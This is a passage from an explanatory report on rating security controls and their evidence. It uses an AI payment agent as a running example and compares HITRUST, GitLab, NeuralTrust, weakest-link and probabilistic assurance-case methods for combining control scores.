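> C8, network isolation, is ASSUMED. Its evidence is a network diagram (E1), but it requires E3. We assume that the live firewall blocks every route from the agent to the bank except through the payment server. If that is false, the agent could make payments that bypass C1 and C2. The network team will read the live rules and attempt connections before launch. The owner is the head of infrastructure.

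The status column should say "assumed" instead of "in place" for a control that is only assumed to work, because few readers open the notes. C3, C5, C6 and C7 have evidence from inspection, so the company should mark them "inspected, not tested in the current configuration" and state the remaining assumption beside that label.

Some owners will resist the "assumed" label because it sounds like an accusation. The label doesn't mean that the control fails, and the head of infrastructure may be right that the isolation works. If he is confident, the quickest way to remove the label is to let someone try the connections that the isolation should block.

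## Scoring effectiveness and confidence separately

Suppose the company gives a control a single score of 2 out of 4. Testers may have tried the control and found it mediocre, or it may look good but have lost two points because nobody had checked it. If the control is mediocre, it needs repair, and another test would waste money. If nobody has checked it, it needs a test before engineers start rebuilding it, because it may already work.

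Replacing the score with a probability would leave the same problem. Suppose tests show that one email filter stops half of all malicious emails. A second filter is untested, and the assessor thinks it is equally likely to stop all of them or none. Each filter has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the next malicious email, so a report that gives only this figure would not distinguish them. But if ten malicious emails arrive, the tested filter has about a 0.1 per cent chance of stopping them all (0.5¹⁰, if the attempts are independent), while the untested one still has a 50 per cent chance. A few trials would show whether the untested filter works, whereas more trials of the tested one would change its estimate little.

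### The two-part record

The solution is to record an effectiveness rating and an evidence grade for each control, together with the reason the grade is no higher and the date of the evidence. The payment agent's record looks like this:

| Control | Effectiveness | Evidence | Why the grade is no higher | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: payment limit | 4 | E4 | Already the top grade | 12 October 2026 |
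| C2: human approval | 4 | E1 | Only a policy and the owner's account | 8 October 2026 |
| C3: email filter | 3 | E2 | Vendor tested another configuration | May 2026 |
| C4: data access rules | 4 | E3 | Only the operators tested it | 14 October 2026 |
| C5: logging | 4 | E2 | Nobody has tried to reconstruct an event | 9 October 2026 |
| C6: alerts | 4 | E2 | Model changed after the drills, and ten were too few | June 2026 |
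| C7: provider's security | 4 | E2 | Report covers the provider's service in general | Period ending 31 March 2026 |
| C8: network isolation | 4 | E1 | Nobody has checked the diagram against the network | February 2026 |

Control owners rate the effectiveness of their own controls. An assessor who has reason to think that a control works less well than its owner's rating indicates should lower the rating and sign the change. She shouldn't lower it just because the evidence is weak, since the evidence grade already accounts for that and the same doubt would count twice. If the evidence is graded E0, it is better to leave the rating blank than to give a number that nobody can support.

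The date is when somebody produced the evidence, or the end of the period it covers. If the company entered the date of the assessment instead, the February diagram for C8 would look new every time somebody copied it into another report.

The record can also be used to follow a control over time. If the network team tested C8 and found several open routes to the bank, its entry might change from 4/E1 to 1/E3. On a single scale, the better evidence could offset the bad result, and the score might not change.

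A control's owner has little to gain from rating it 1, so if she does, the company can start repairs without first paying for a test to confirm the rating.

US intelligence analysts have a similar rule. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. It gives each likelihood term a fixed percentage range, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". It gives no percentages for confidence, which may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

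A paper from the National Intelligence University reports that assessments combining the two confused senior officials. A sentence such as "we have low confidence that the isolation is very likely to work" is hard to interpret. For C8, the company could write: "The head of infrastructure thinks that the isolation very likely blocks every route to the bank except the payment server. Our confidence in this is low, because nobody has compared the diagram with the live network."

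The company can usually test its own controls, so it has less excuse for leaving its confidence low than an intelligence analyst, who often cannot get better evidence about a foreign government's plans.

### How HITRUST and GitLab treat evidence

Many companies already use a scheme that gives each control or requirement one score. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, has one of the most detailed. In a guide to its method, HITRUST (2020) divides 100 points among five levels of maturity:

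| Level | What the assessor looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that requires the control | 15 |
| Procedure | Instructions for carrying it out | 20 |
| Implemented | The control in use wherever it applies | 40 |
| Measured | Regular checks that it still works | 10 |
| Managed | Action on the results of those checks | 15 |

The assessor awards 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the points at each level. The guide's example is a hospital that has to encrypt its portable devices. Its policy covers every device, but it has not yet encrypted a few Mac laptops. It gets all the points for policy, 75 per cent each for procedure and implementation, 25 per cent for measurement and none for management. The total is 62.5, although the guide prints 62.25.

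With these weights, a control with complete documents and full implementation but no measurement or management scores 75. A control that covers only half of the devices but gets full marks at the other four levels scores 80. A company that encrypts half of its laptops and monitors the project carefully could therefore score higher than one that encrypts all of them without monitoring.

HITRUST would defend this by saying that it measures maturity. The guide argues that an organisation with mature controls is more likely to keep operating them in the same way. Maturity may be a reasonable basis for predicting how a supplier will perform next year, but it doesn't show whether a particular laptop was encrypted when it was lost.

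Evidence affects the score mainly through the level called Measured. Under the HITRUST (2023) rubric, a company whose checks cover the whole requirement gets a quarter of the level's points if the control's owner does the checking, and half if someone independent does. If the checker also tracks the results over time against a stated threshold or target, the company gets three quarters of the points for checks by the owner and all of them for independent checks. Because the level is worth 10 points, independent checks add only 2.5 points to the total. On the E scale, independence can decide whether a test is E3 or E4.

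HITRUST's rules for assessors also control the quality of evidence. For a control that staff carry out daily, the assessor must test at least 25 days. An outside assessor can rely on the organisation's own testing only if it is at most 90 days old, and on third-party reports for up to a year. If an assessor started work on the payment agent on 20 October, the June drills for C6 would be too old, but the provider's report for C7 would still be acceptable.

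Under such rules, every validated score rests on a minimum of evidence, which reduces the need for a separate grade. But the minimum may be too low for the purpose. After twenty-five days without an exception, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 11.3 per cent. For an automated control, HITRUST accepts a single test if the assessor also checks the settings and confirms that the system behaves as configured. A single test makes sense for a server that applies a fixed rule, but it is far too little for an email filter that uses a language model, which would probably count as automated too.

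HITRUST uses the same scoring for its AI security certification. A company adds as many as 44 AI requirements to an ordinary HITRUST assessment, and HITRUST refers assessors to its general handbook for how to score them. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the type of assessment. The company can inherit results for 25 of the 44 requirements, at least in part, from a participating AI provider. A customer who sees only the final score can't tell how much of it the company inherited.

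Scores from different HITRUST assessments may not be comparable either. HITRUST's *Requirement Scoring Calculator* supports current and older weights and lets users leave out the levels for measurement and management. The compliance software company Vanta gives the same five weights as the 2020 guide, but says that r2, the assessment with the two-year certificate, adds the four levels other than implementation.

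GitLab, a software company that publishes its internal handbook, has a simpler scheme. Its *Control Health and Effectiveness Rating (CHER) Procedure* rates each control by the problems that the security team has found and not yet closed. Ratings run from 1, "Fully Effective", for a control with no open problems, to 5, "Ineffective", for one with an open high-risk problem. More serious problems give a worse rating, which helps managers decide what to repair.

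The procedure doesn't record how thoroughly anyone tested a control. GitLab's security team normally assigns the rating after testing, so a 1 should mean more than that no problems are on record. But a thorough test and a superficial one both lead to a 1 if neither finds a problem. If the payment company used the same rule without requiring a test, C8 would get the best rating because nobody had looked for open routes. The rule also gives the owner of a control rated 1 a reason to avoid further testing, since more testing can only worsen the rating.

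GitLab gives a rating of 0 to controls that it has deliberately not implemented because other controls are sufficient. This status is useful, but the zeros can distort averages. GitLab allows its staff to average the ratings for a family of controls, and its procedure has no instruction to leave out the zeros. Two controls rated 3 average 3, "Partially Effective". Adding an unimplemented control rated 0 improves the average to 2, "Substantially Effective".

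### When a result is missing

Anyone designing a scheme with a single score also has to decide how to score a control that nobody could assess. TrustLens, for example, a product from the vendor NeuralTrust, scores the security of AI systems from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more risk. According to NeuralTrust's *Risk & findings*, a control that passes adds nothing to the score, an unknown result adds 30 per cent of the control's weight, a partial pass adds 50 per cent, and a fail adds the full weight.

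A company can therefore get a better score by withholding data than by showing that a control partly works. Suppose a system has eight equally weighted controls, and four pass while four partly work. If the score is a weighted average, as the description suggests, it comes to 25, which NeuralTrust classes as medium risk. If the company blocks access to the data on the four weaker controls, the score falls to 15, which is low risk. If it blocks access to the data on all eight, the score is 30, which is better than the 50 it would get if all eight partly worked.

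NeuralTrust says unknown results usually come from missing permissions, so most gaps are probably accidental. It also reports the share of controls it could assess, and advises users to investigate systems with many unknowns before trusting the score. In the example, this share would fall from 100 to 50 per cent, which should make a careful reader suspicious, but someone who sees only the words "low risk" would miss the drop.

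NeuralTrust doesn't explain the 30 per cent. It would be a fair average if, for example, three in ten unknown controls failed and the rest passed. But it would soon stop being fair once owners understood the rule, because those with good results would share them and those with bad results would not, leaving the unknown controls worse than average. At 50 per cent, an owner whose control fails would still gain by hiding the result. The gain disappears only if an unknown result is penalised as heavily as a failure.

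The table shows what happens to the score if the four partly working controls become unknown and the company chooses another rule.

| Treatment of the four unknown results | Score | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as 30 per cent | 15 | Low |
| Give no credit, as for a failure | 50 | High |
| Show the lowest and highest possible scores | 0 to 50 | Low to high |
| Leave them out of the calculation | 0 | Low |
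| For comparison: the true results | 25 | Medium |

Giving no credit is simple and hard to exploit. It also matches the PCAOB's rule that an auditor who lacks evidence about a control must assume the maximum risk. But it can make a system look worse than it is, and it gives a control of unknown effectiveness the same score as a broken one. A manager with a limited budget might then replace C8 when an afternoon spent checking the firewall rules would have shown that it worked.

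A range is more accurate, because it shows how much the missing results could matter. For the payment agent, the company could report that between one and three of the three critical controls work, since only C1 has passed a test. But ranges quickly become wide. A buyer can do little with a range of "low to high", and a salesperson will quote whichever end suits the customer.

A separate status, such as "unknown", "assumed" or Srivastava's "unresolved", shows why there is a gap and what to do about it. But it doesn't determine how to count the control in a total. If the company leaves unknown controls out, as in the fourth row, it implicitly assumes that they are as good as the ones it checked.

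These approaches work best together. The company can record a separate status, give no credit when deciding whether to rely on a critical control, and use a range in any numerical summary. The argument for combining them is based on incentives, and nobody has shown that doing so leads to better decisions than, say, giving no credit everywhere.

An unknown result is also different from a requirement that doesn't apply. HITRUST leaves inapplicable requirements out of the score, but the assessor has to give a reason. For example, a rule about issuing hardware tokens is irrelevant to a company that doesn't use them. But if a company bans wireless access points, the assessor can't skip the rules about them, because an employee might have plugged one in. She has to ask whether the company looks for unauthorised access points and what it does when it finds one.

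### The case for a single score

A company with forty suppliers and eight controls for each would have 320 two-part entries, and few buyers would read them all. A single score for each supplier lets the buyer sort them in a minute and ask further questions about the worst. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, rates AI models from 0 to 100 with a grade from A to F, and says the grades have proved useful in deciding which models to buy and deploy. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) similarly defends risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. He finds them effective for getting quick results in a workshop and presenting them, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

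Scoring confidence separately also has disadvantages. Assessors have one more thing to disagree about, and some readers will look only at the effectiveness scores because they mainly want to know how well the controls work. If the confidence scores are in smaller print, these readers may see a column of 4s for effectiveness and miss that the evidence is weak.

One response is to include the amount of evidence in the single score, as the security tool Prowler does with its ThreatScore. The score depends on both the share of checks that passed and the number of checks, on the grounds that more findings justify more confidence. But a thousand automatic checks of a system's settings are still inspections, and they may not show whether an approver would spot a fraudulent invoice. The reader also can't tell whether a low score came from failed checks or from too few checks.

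This loss matters when a company uses the score to decide whether to give an agent access to a bank account. It may not matter if a buyer is only choosing which supplier to call first, because the buyer will find out more on the phone. "4/E1" is only three characters longer than "4", so leaving out the evidence grade saves little.

### Arithmetic on ranks

Once a record has two figures, somebody will probably suggest multiplying them. It seems to reward controls that are both good and well tested, and C1 would indeed come out on top with 16. But the products below it are misleading:

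| Record | What the company knows | Product | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/E1 | The owner says the control works fully | 4 | Test it |
| 2/E2 | An inspection suggests that it is mediocre | 4 | Find the weakness and repair it |
| 1/E4 | Independent testers found that it barely works | 4 | Replace it or stop relying on it |

Both scales are ordinal, so their numbers show only an order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such numbers merely stand in for labels, so multiplying them makes no more sense than multiplying "high" by "moderate". Adding them would be valid only if the steps were equal, and nobody has shown that the step from E1 to E2 is as large as the one from E3 to E4, or that either is worth one point of effectiveness. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, makes the same criticism of numerical security ratings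 in *The Cyberrisk Quantification Journey*, and adds that people can cheat such systems.

The products also depend on where the numbering starts. A control at 3/E1 gets 3 and a control at 1/E4 gets 4, so the control that barely works ranks higher. If the company numbered the same five evidence grades from 1 to 5, the products would be 6 and 5, and the order would reverse. Zeros cause another problem, which Krisper also describes. A 0 on one scale makes the product 0, whatever the score on the other. A control that independent testers have proved useless would get the same 0 as one that might be excellent but has no evidence.

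Similar errors occur in risk matrices. Krisper repeats an example in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, but the second would get the higher risk rating because each spill is more severe. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. These results concern risks and don't carry over directly to the two-part record, but they show that calculating with categories can lead to serious errors.

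Categories also create sudden jumps in the score. Under HITRUST's bands, a company that has implemented 65 per cent of a requirement across all its systems gets 20 of the 40 points for implementation, while one that has implemented 66 per cent gets 30. A company that has implemented 89 per cent also gets 30.

Krisper concludes that organisations should abandon risk matrices and instead estimate probabilities and losses with their uncertainty. Where the payment company has test results, it can follow this advice by keeping the measurements in the record. "No successes in 60 attempts, upper bound 4.9 per cent" contains more information than a score of 4, and the company can use it in later calculations. The company has no measurements for C2 and C8. An estimated range would make its uncertainty explicit, but the range would be only an opinion until somebody runs a test.

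If the company wants a single result for each control, it can use a lookup table instead of a formula. The table gives an action for each combination of rating and grade, such as "test before launch" for a critical control at 4/E1. HITRUST uses a lookup table within each maturity level, though it then adds up the points. Somebody still has to choose the actions, but anyone who disagrees can see exactly which combination they disagree about.

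## Combining control scores into an overall conclusion

A lookup table gives the company an action for each control, but the head of finance has to make a single decision about whether the agent may send payments. She needs a rule that combines the eight results into one conclusion. The same eight records can produce a score of 25 per cent or 100 per cent, depending on the rule.

### Six rules for the same eight records

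The simplest rule is to average the owners' ratings. They total 31 out of 32, or 97 per cent, regardless of how strong the evidence behind them is.

The company could instead discount each rating by its evidence grade, multiplying it by 0 for E0, 0.25 for E1, 0.5 for E2, 0.75 for E3 and 1 for E4. C1, the payment limit, keeps all 4 points. C4 gets 3, C5, C6 and C7 get 2 each, C3 gets 1.5, and C2 and C8 get 1 each. The total is 16.5 out of 32, or 52 per cent.

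A stricter company might give credit only to tested controls. C1 and C4 would then get 4 points each and the other six would get none, so the score would be 8 out of 32, or 25 per cent. But if the company left the six untested controls out of the total, the score would be 8 out of 8, or 100 per cent.

Two other rules involve no arithmetic. Under a weakest-link rule, the system gets the lowest evidence grade of any control, which is E1. Under a required-grade rule, every critical control needs E3 and every other control needs E2. C2 (human approval) and C8 (network isolation) are critical and have only E1, so the conclusion is "not supported".

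The table also shows the results after two possible rounds of testing. In one, C2 and C8 pass tests at E3. In the other, the company leaves C2 and C8 as they are, and independent testers confirm the ratings of C3 (the email filter), C5 (logging) and C6 (alerts).

| Rule | Today | C2 and C8 pass at E3 | C3, C5 and C6 pass at E4 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of owners' ratings | 97% | 97% | 97% |
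| Average discounted by evidence grade | 52% | 64% | 69% |
| Credit for tested controls only | 25% | 50% | 59% |
| Untested controls left out | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Lowest evidence grade | E1 | E2 | E1 |
| Required grades | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |

If the company ignores the two critical gaps, C2 and C8, the discounted average rises to 69 per cent, although nobody knows whether the agent can bypass the payment server. Closing those gaps instead raises the average to just 64 per cent, but only this changes the conclusion under the required-grade rule.

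Bad test results also affect the scores in odd ways. Suppose the network team tests C8, finds open routes to the bank, and changes the control's record from 4/E1 to 1/E3. The plain average is still 88 per cent. The discounted average falls by only one point, to 51 per cent, because C8 loses points for effectiveness but gains nearly as many for evidence. If the company leaves out untested controls, its score drops from 100 to 75 per cent, so it would have scored higher without running the test.

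The discounts are not based on measurement. The payment agent would score 44 per cent with discounts of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for E1, E2 and E3, and 69 per cent with 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Both sets put the grades in the right order, and the E scale gives no reason to prefer either.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

For a launch decision, the required-grade rule is the best of the six, because a strong result for one control can't make up for a missing result for another. But the rule must also require each critical control to have met its threshold. A careful test that finds open routes is E3 evidence about C8, so a rule based only on grades would pass a control that testers had just broken. For the other controls, the company has to set a lowest acceptable rating, or an email filter that an inspector found switched off would pass at 0/E2.

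If a critical control fails its test, the conclusion should be "refuted" rather than "not supported", so that the company knows the control needs repair.

The required-grade rule depends heavily on which controls the company calls critical. If someone reclassified C8 as non-critical, an afternoon reading the firewall rules would be enough to pass it, without anyone trying a connection. The rule also doesn't show progress, since a company with two gaps gets the same "not supported" as a company with eight.

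The discounted average is useful for tracking that progress. If either C2 or C8 passes a test at E3 in November, the score rises from 52 to 58 per cent, and the head of finance can see that somebody is working on the evidence. The comparison is fair only if the list of controls and the weights stay the same. If the company added eight trivial controls, each rated 4 with E4 evidence, its score would rise to 76 per cent. The 52 per cent means little by itself and isn't the probability that the agent is safe.

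Crediting only tested controls gives a floor, which may suit a customer who trusts nothing else, but it gives logs that an assessor has inspected no more credit than logs that nobody has seen. The owners' average only summarises their opinions, but comparing it with the tested score shows that 23 of the 31 points they claim come from controls that nobody has tested in the current configuration. The report can fairly say that "both tested controls passed" if it adds that there are eight controls. Reporting "100 per cent" leaves out how few of the controls were tested, which is what the reader most needs to know.

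### When the lowest result decides

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a weakest-link rule for outside assessors. The assessor interviews people involved with an AI system, from its leaders to its users, and collects material such as data, code and test results. The report template divides the system's life into five stages, from the first business case to monitoring after launch, and the stages into 41 subcategories. The assessor rates each subcategory twice, once for the organisation's process and once for the outcome, on a scale of 1 (lagging), 2 (basic), 3 (intermediate) and 4 (industry-leading).

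The assessor then rates each stage as follows.

| Finding in the stage | Stage rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of access prevented the assessor from rating a subcategory | 1 |
| At least one subcategory is lagging | 2 |
| The lowest subcategory is basic | 3 |
| Every subcategory is intermediate or better | 4 |

The lowest-rated stage sets the rating for the whole system. If the assessor has inadequate access to any stage, the system gets the lowest overall rating, below a system that the assessor has examined and found lagging. An organisation therefore can't improve its rating by withholding files, as it could if an unknown result ranked above a bad one.

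The drawback is that the overall rating can hide a known failure. A system with a lagging result in one stage and a missing file in another gets 1, for inadequate access, so anyone who reads only that number won't learn of the failure. The full report avoids this by giving a rating for every stage and subcategory. The rule also lowers the ratings of systems that depend on suppliers. If an assessor of the payment agent required access to the model provider's servers for C7, the agent would get a 1 even if C2 and C8 had passed their tests.

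Under a weakest-link rule, any one of the 82 ratings (two for each of 41 subcategories) can lower the result. Suppose every rating should be "intermediate", but the assessor has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly giving "basic" each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 56 per cent (1 − 0.99⁸²), and one is enough to lower the overall rating from 4 to 3. If the ratings were averaged instead, most such errors would barely change the result. An assessor who uses a weakest-link rule should therefore check the lowest ratings again before reporting them.

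Kim and colleagues tried their framework on a tool for tagging business documents, which its owner had already shut down, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed 11 people and uncovered problems. In one project, the team hadn't properly consulted the intended users at the start and built something that, according to one participant, nobody was asking for. But the researchers collected no data on outcomes, such as the models' recorded performance. On a strict reading of their rule, both systems would get a 1 for inadequate access.

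Six experts also commented on the framework. Most found it sound, although some thought assessors might judge the same system differently. These early trials support the interview questions more than the rollup rule, because nobody compared decisions made with the rule to decisions made without it.

### A better total with the same worst case

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, calculate both a total and a worst case, which can lead to different conclusions. An assessor scores each control from 0 to 3 by inspecting specified files. Fixed rules convert these scores into a feasibility level for each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A level of 0 means the controls against the technique are strong, and 3 means at least one core defence is missing. The summary index is the sum of each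 technique's feasibility multiplied by its impact.

The researchers assessed five open-source projects against 54 techniques and set the impact of every technique to 2. The highest possible result was therefore 6 for a single technique and 324 for the index. They then recalculated the results as if each project had eight specified controls at full strength, or seven where one didn't apply.

For KServe, software for running AI models, the index fell from 198 to 184. All of the improvement came from seven attack techniques that were already fairly difficult, which moved from feasibility 1 to 0. The 19 techniques at level 3 and the nine at level 2 did not change. In the weakest project, the index fell by 18 per cent, but 43 of the 54 techniques remained at the highest level. The worst case stayed at 6 in all five projects.

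These improvements were hypothetical, so the researchers also added an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic code scan to copies of KServe and vLLM, another program for running models. In each project, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0, and none left the highest level.

An attacker can choose the technique that still works, so a lower total is not very reassuring if the easiest attack is as easy as before. Huang and colleagues call the index a secondary heuristic and rely mainly on the number of techniques at each level. A company that tracks a discounted average could similarly report its lowest critical result next to the average.

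Their rule for combining controls is also more careful than always taking the lowest score. A defence gets the lowest score among its controls if it needs all of them, and the highest if they are alternatives. For the payment agent, the scores therefore have to be combined separately for each harm. C1, C2 and C8 are all necessary to stop a large fraudulent payment, so that protection gets E1, the lowest of the three scores. For a small fraudulent payment, C3 and C6 might be alternatives, since either the filter or the alert could stop it. Both have E2, so that protection gets E2.

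The method stopped working when the researchers treated every control as necessary. All five projects scored 324, the worst possible total, before and after the improvements, because a single weak control kept each defence at that score however much the others improved. The weakest-link rule has the same effect on the payment agent if only C8 passes its test, because C2 keeps the overall grade at E1. A company that used such a rule to reward progress would give no reward for half of the work.

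Missing evidence gets a 0 in this framework, the same score as a missing control. Huang and colleagues used only files from public code repositories, so a project that keeps a good incident response plan in a private document could get no credit for it. They acknowledge that this may overstate how feasible attacks are.

Disagreements between assessors can also affect the overall conclusion. When two people scored 15 controls in two projects, their scores matched in 60 per cent of cases. Nearly all the other scores differed by only one level, which the researchers expect to have a limited effect. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. If a core defence depends on such a control, that difference can decide whether an attack gets the highest feasibility level.

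Huang and colleagues used automated proof software to confirm that, under their rules, strengthening a control can never make an attack look easier. A company could check its own rollup for a similar fault, a score that can rise when a test goes badly. The discounted average has this fault. If a test shows that C8 should score only 2, its record changes from 4/E1 to 2/E3, its points rise from 1 to 1.5, and the overall score goes up to 53 per cent. A proof of this kind can rule out such faults, but it can't show that the assessor scored the controls correctly or that the catalogue includes the attack that will happen.

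### Several things that all have to be true

Probabilities seem to offer a way around the problems with ranks, because there are correct rules for combining them. Suppose the company wants to conclude that no large fraudulent payment will leave the bank. This requires at least five premises:

- Every payment from the agent goes through the payment server.
- The server holds every payment above the limit.
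- Only members of the finance team can approve a held payment.
- The approver refuses it if it is fraudulent.
- Nobody can change the payment after approval.

Suppose the company is 90 per cent sure of each of the five premises. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Averaging the five probabilities would still give 90 per cent.

If the company doesn't know whether the premises are independent, it can still calculate that the conclusion has a probability between 50 and 90 per cent. Each of the five premises has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. In the worst case, no two premises are ever wrong together, so these chances add up to 50 per cent and the conclusion has a probability of 50 per cent. In the best case, the premises are either all right or all wrong, for example because they all depend on whether the same engineer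 understood the system, and the conclusion has a probability of 90 per cent.

A weakest-link rule is therefore optimistic when several premises are uncertain, because it would put the conclusion at 90 per cent, the best case. This is another reason to require strong rather than moderate evidence for every critical control.

The calculation also depends on the list of premises being complete. If the company had forgotten the fifth premise, the independent figure would have risen from 59 to 66 per cent, although the agent would have been no safer. The company could not have detected the omission from the probabilities of the first four premises.

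A worse mistake is to treat necessary controls as layers of protection. C1, C2 and C8 are all necessary, so the failure of any one is enough for a serious harm. If each fails independently on 5 per cent of the relevant attacks, at least one fails on about 14 per cent of them (1 − 0.95³). Multiplying the three failure rates, as if all three controls had to fail, would give about 0.01 per cent, which is too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

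### Backup controls that fail together

Multiplication may be appropriate when one control backs up another. Suppose the alerts fail to stop 10 per cent of small fraudulent payments, and the email filter misses 20 per cent of the emails behind such payments. A fraud succeeds only if both controls fail. If their failures are independent, both fail in 2 per cent of cases.

Unless we assume that the two controls fail independently, the share of attacks that get past both could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. Out of 100 attacks, the alerts fail on ten and the filter fails on 20. If the ten are all among the 20, ten frauds succeed and the filter has added nothing. If there is no overlap, every attack meets at least one working control, so none succeeds. These two limits are the Fréchet bounds, which Srivastava recommends using unless there is evidence that the failures are independent.

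A modest shared weakness can greatly increase how often two controls fail together. Suppose 5 per cent of attacks defeat both controls for a common reason, such as a convincing imitation of a real supplier, and the other failures are independent. The controls still fail individually on 10 and 20 per cent of attacks, but they fail together on about 5.8 per cent, nearly three times the 2 per cent expected if all failures were independent.

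An attacker will look for weaknesses that two controls share. If the filter and the alerts use the same model, a message that causes one to classify a payment as routine may do the same to the other. Both controls may also depend on the same login, so that a stolen password disables both. Srivastava would treat two controls as possibly correlated until someone has tested them with both degraded.

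The company can test the two controls together by sending attacks through both and counting how many get past both. If none of 60 attacks does, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 4.9 per cent, well below the worst case of 10 per cent. The company doesn't have to assume that the controls fail independently, but the attacks must still be independent and realistic.

Dependence has opposite effects in the two kinds of calculation. Overlapping doubts help when every premise is necessary, because a single fact may settle all the doubts, but overlapping failures are dangerous when controls back each other up. An assessor has to know how the controls are connected before she can say whether dependence makes the overall conclusion too cautious or too confident.

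When controls are alternatives, counting only the strongest one gives the cautious end of the Fréchet bounds. The alerts alone would let through 10 per cent, so the company assumes that the two controls together also let through 10 per cent until a test of the combination supports a lower figure.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

Engineers have long argued about whether such calculations suit a whole safety argument. They present the argument as an assurance case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system has some property, such as being safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes an approach in which engineers first check whether the argument is sound, meaning roughly that the main claim must be true if all the supporting claims are, and then assess confidence. They also record doubts about the argument, called defeaters, and how the team dealt with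 them.

For the payment agent, "someone could change the payment after approval" is a defeater. If the team finds that the server locks payments after approval, it should record both the doubt and the evidence that removed it. Otherwise the next assessor will have to raise the same doubt.

Assurance 2.0 includes two simple ways to calculate confidence in the main claim. The "product" method multiplies the probabilities of the supporting claims, and the "sum of doubts" method adds up their chances of being wrong. These methods gave the 59 and 50 per cent for the five premises. But according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single attribute or measurement. In its 2024 slides, the security consultancy NCC Group describes the calculation as a way to explore assessments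 and trade-offs, and leaves the verdict to a separate overall evaluation.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to a seven-component part of an argument that an advanced AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyber attacks. For 95 per cent confidence in that part's overall claim, each component needs 99.3 per cent confidence. The two methods give the same figure to one decimal place because they differ little when the doubts are small. For the same overall confidence, the company would need about 99 per cent confidence in each of the payment agent's five premises.

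They expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, particularly for judgments about the future, and a complete argument would have many more than seven components. The requirement might be lower if several arguments supported the same claim, but only to the extent that the arguments were really different. Two arguments that rely on the same test can both fail if that test is flawed.

The company can't take its probabilities directly from test results either, because the 95 per cent confidence level of C1's test isn't the probability that C1 works. Someone has to estimate that probability by judgment. Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates and revise them after seeing the others' reasons. They argue that this makes the estimates more reproducible and transparent. But the models'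 estimates can converge on a wrong answer, just as those of human graders can.

A high confidence figure may also reflect a modest claim. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a strong claim with lower confidence or a weaker claim with higher confidence. The company could be much more confident that "at most 5 per cent of forced attempts get past the limit" than that "no attempt ever will". Readers can't tell which kind of claim was made from the confidence level alone, so the report has to state the claim beside the number.

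In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed proposed methods of calculating confidence, 12 of them by Rushby's (2017) count. They knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Supporters usually presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

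Graydon and Holloway also gave counterexamples to the methods. An invented case shows why a plausible example is weak support for a method. Suppose a method averages the confidence in the five premises about the payment agent. If confidence in each is 90 per cent, the average is 90 per cent, which looks reasonable. If the company then learns that the agent can bypass the server, confidence in the first premise falls to zero, but the average is still 72 per cent. A company that relied on that score would let a fraud through.

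The product and sum-of-doubts methods don't have this fault. If a necessary premise has a probability of zero, the product is zero and the sum of doubts leaves no confidence. Defenders of Assurance 2.0 say a newer method, which uses elementary rules such as the Fréchet bounds and accounts for how the claims depend on each other, avoids the published counterexamples. That is a real improvement, but it shows only that the method doesn't fail in those cases. Nobody has yet compared its figures with how often such claims turn out to be true, which would require data from many systems over several years.

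The two sides have similar views on accuracy. Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to produce credible figures, but they think much of the benefit comes from trying, because a team that has to justify 90 per cent for each premise will notice doubts it would otherwise miss. To decide which doubts to tackle first, they consider how much a doubt affects confidence in the main claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work is needed to resolve it. On these criteria, C8 should come first, because an open route would also defeat C1 and C2, and checking for one is quick.

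Aviation mostly avoids the calculation by specifying the work developers must do. According to Rushby, the DO-178C standard for aircraft software has 71 objectives at Level A, the most demanding level, and developers must meet 33 of them with independence. Level D has 26 objectives, five of them with independence. The required-grade rule for the payment agent is a much simpler version of the same idea. Barrett and colleagues note that no comparable standard exists for advanced AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

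Graydon and Holloway's objection also applies to the required-grade rule, since nobody has tested whether the rule leads to good decisions. The rule's advantage is that "not supported" means only that certain evidence is missing, which anyone can check. A figure of "59 per cent" looks like a measurement, although nobody has measured what it is supposed to represent.

### An unresolved claim is not a safe one

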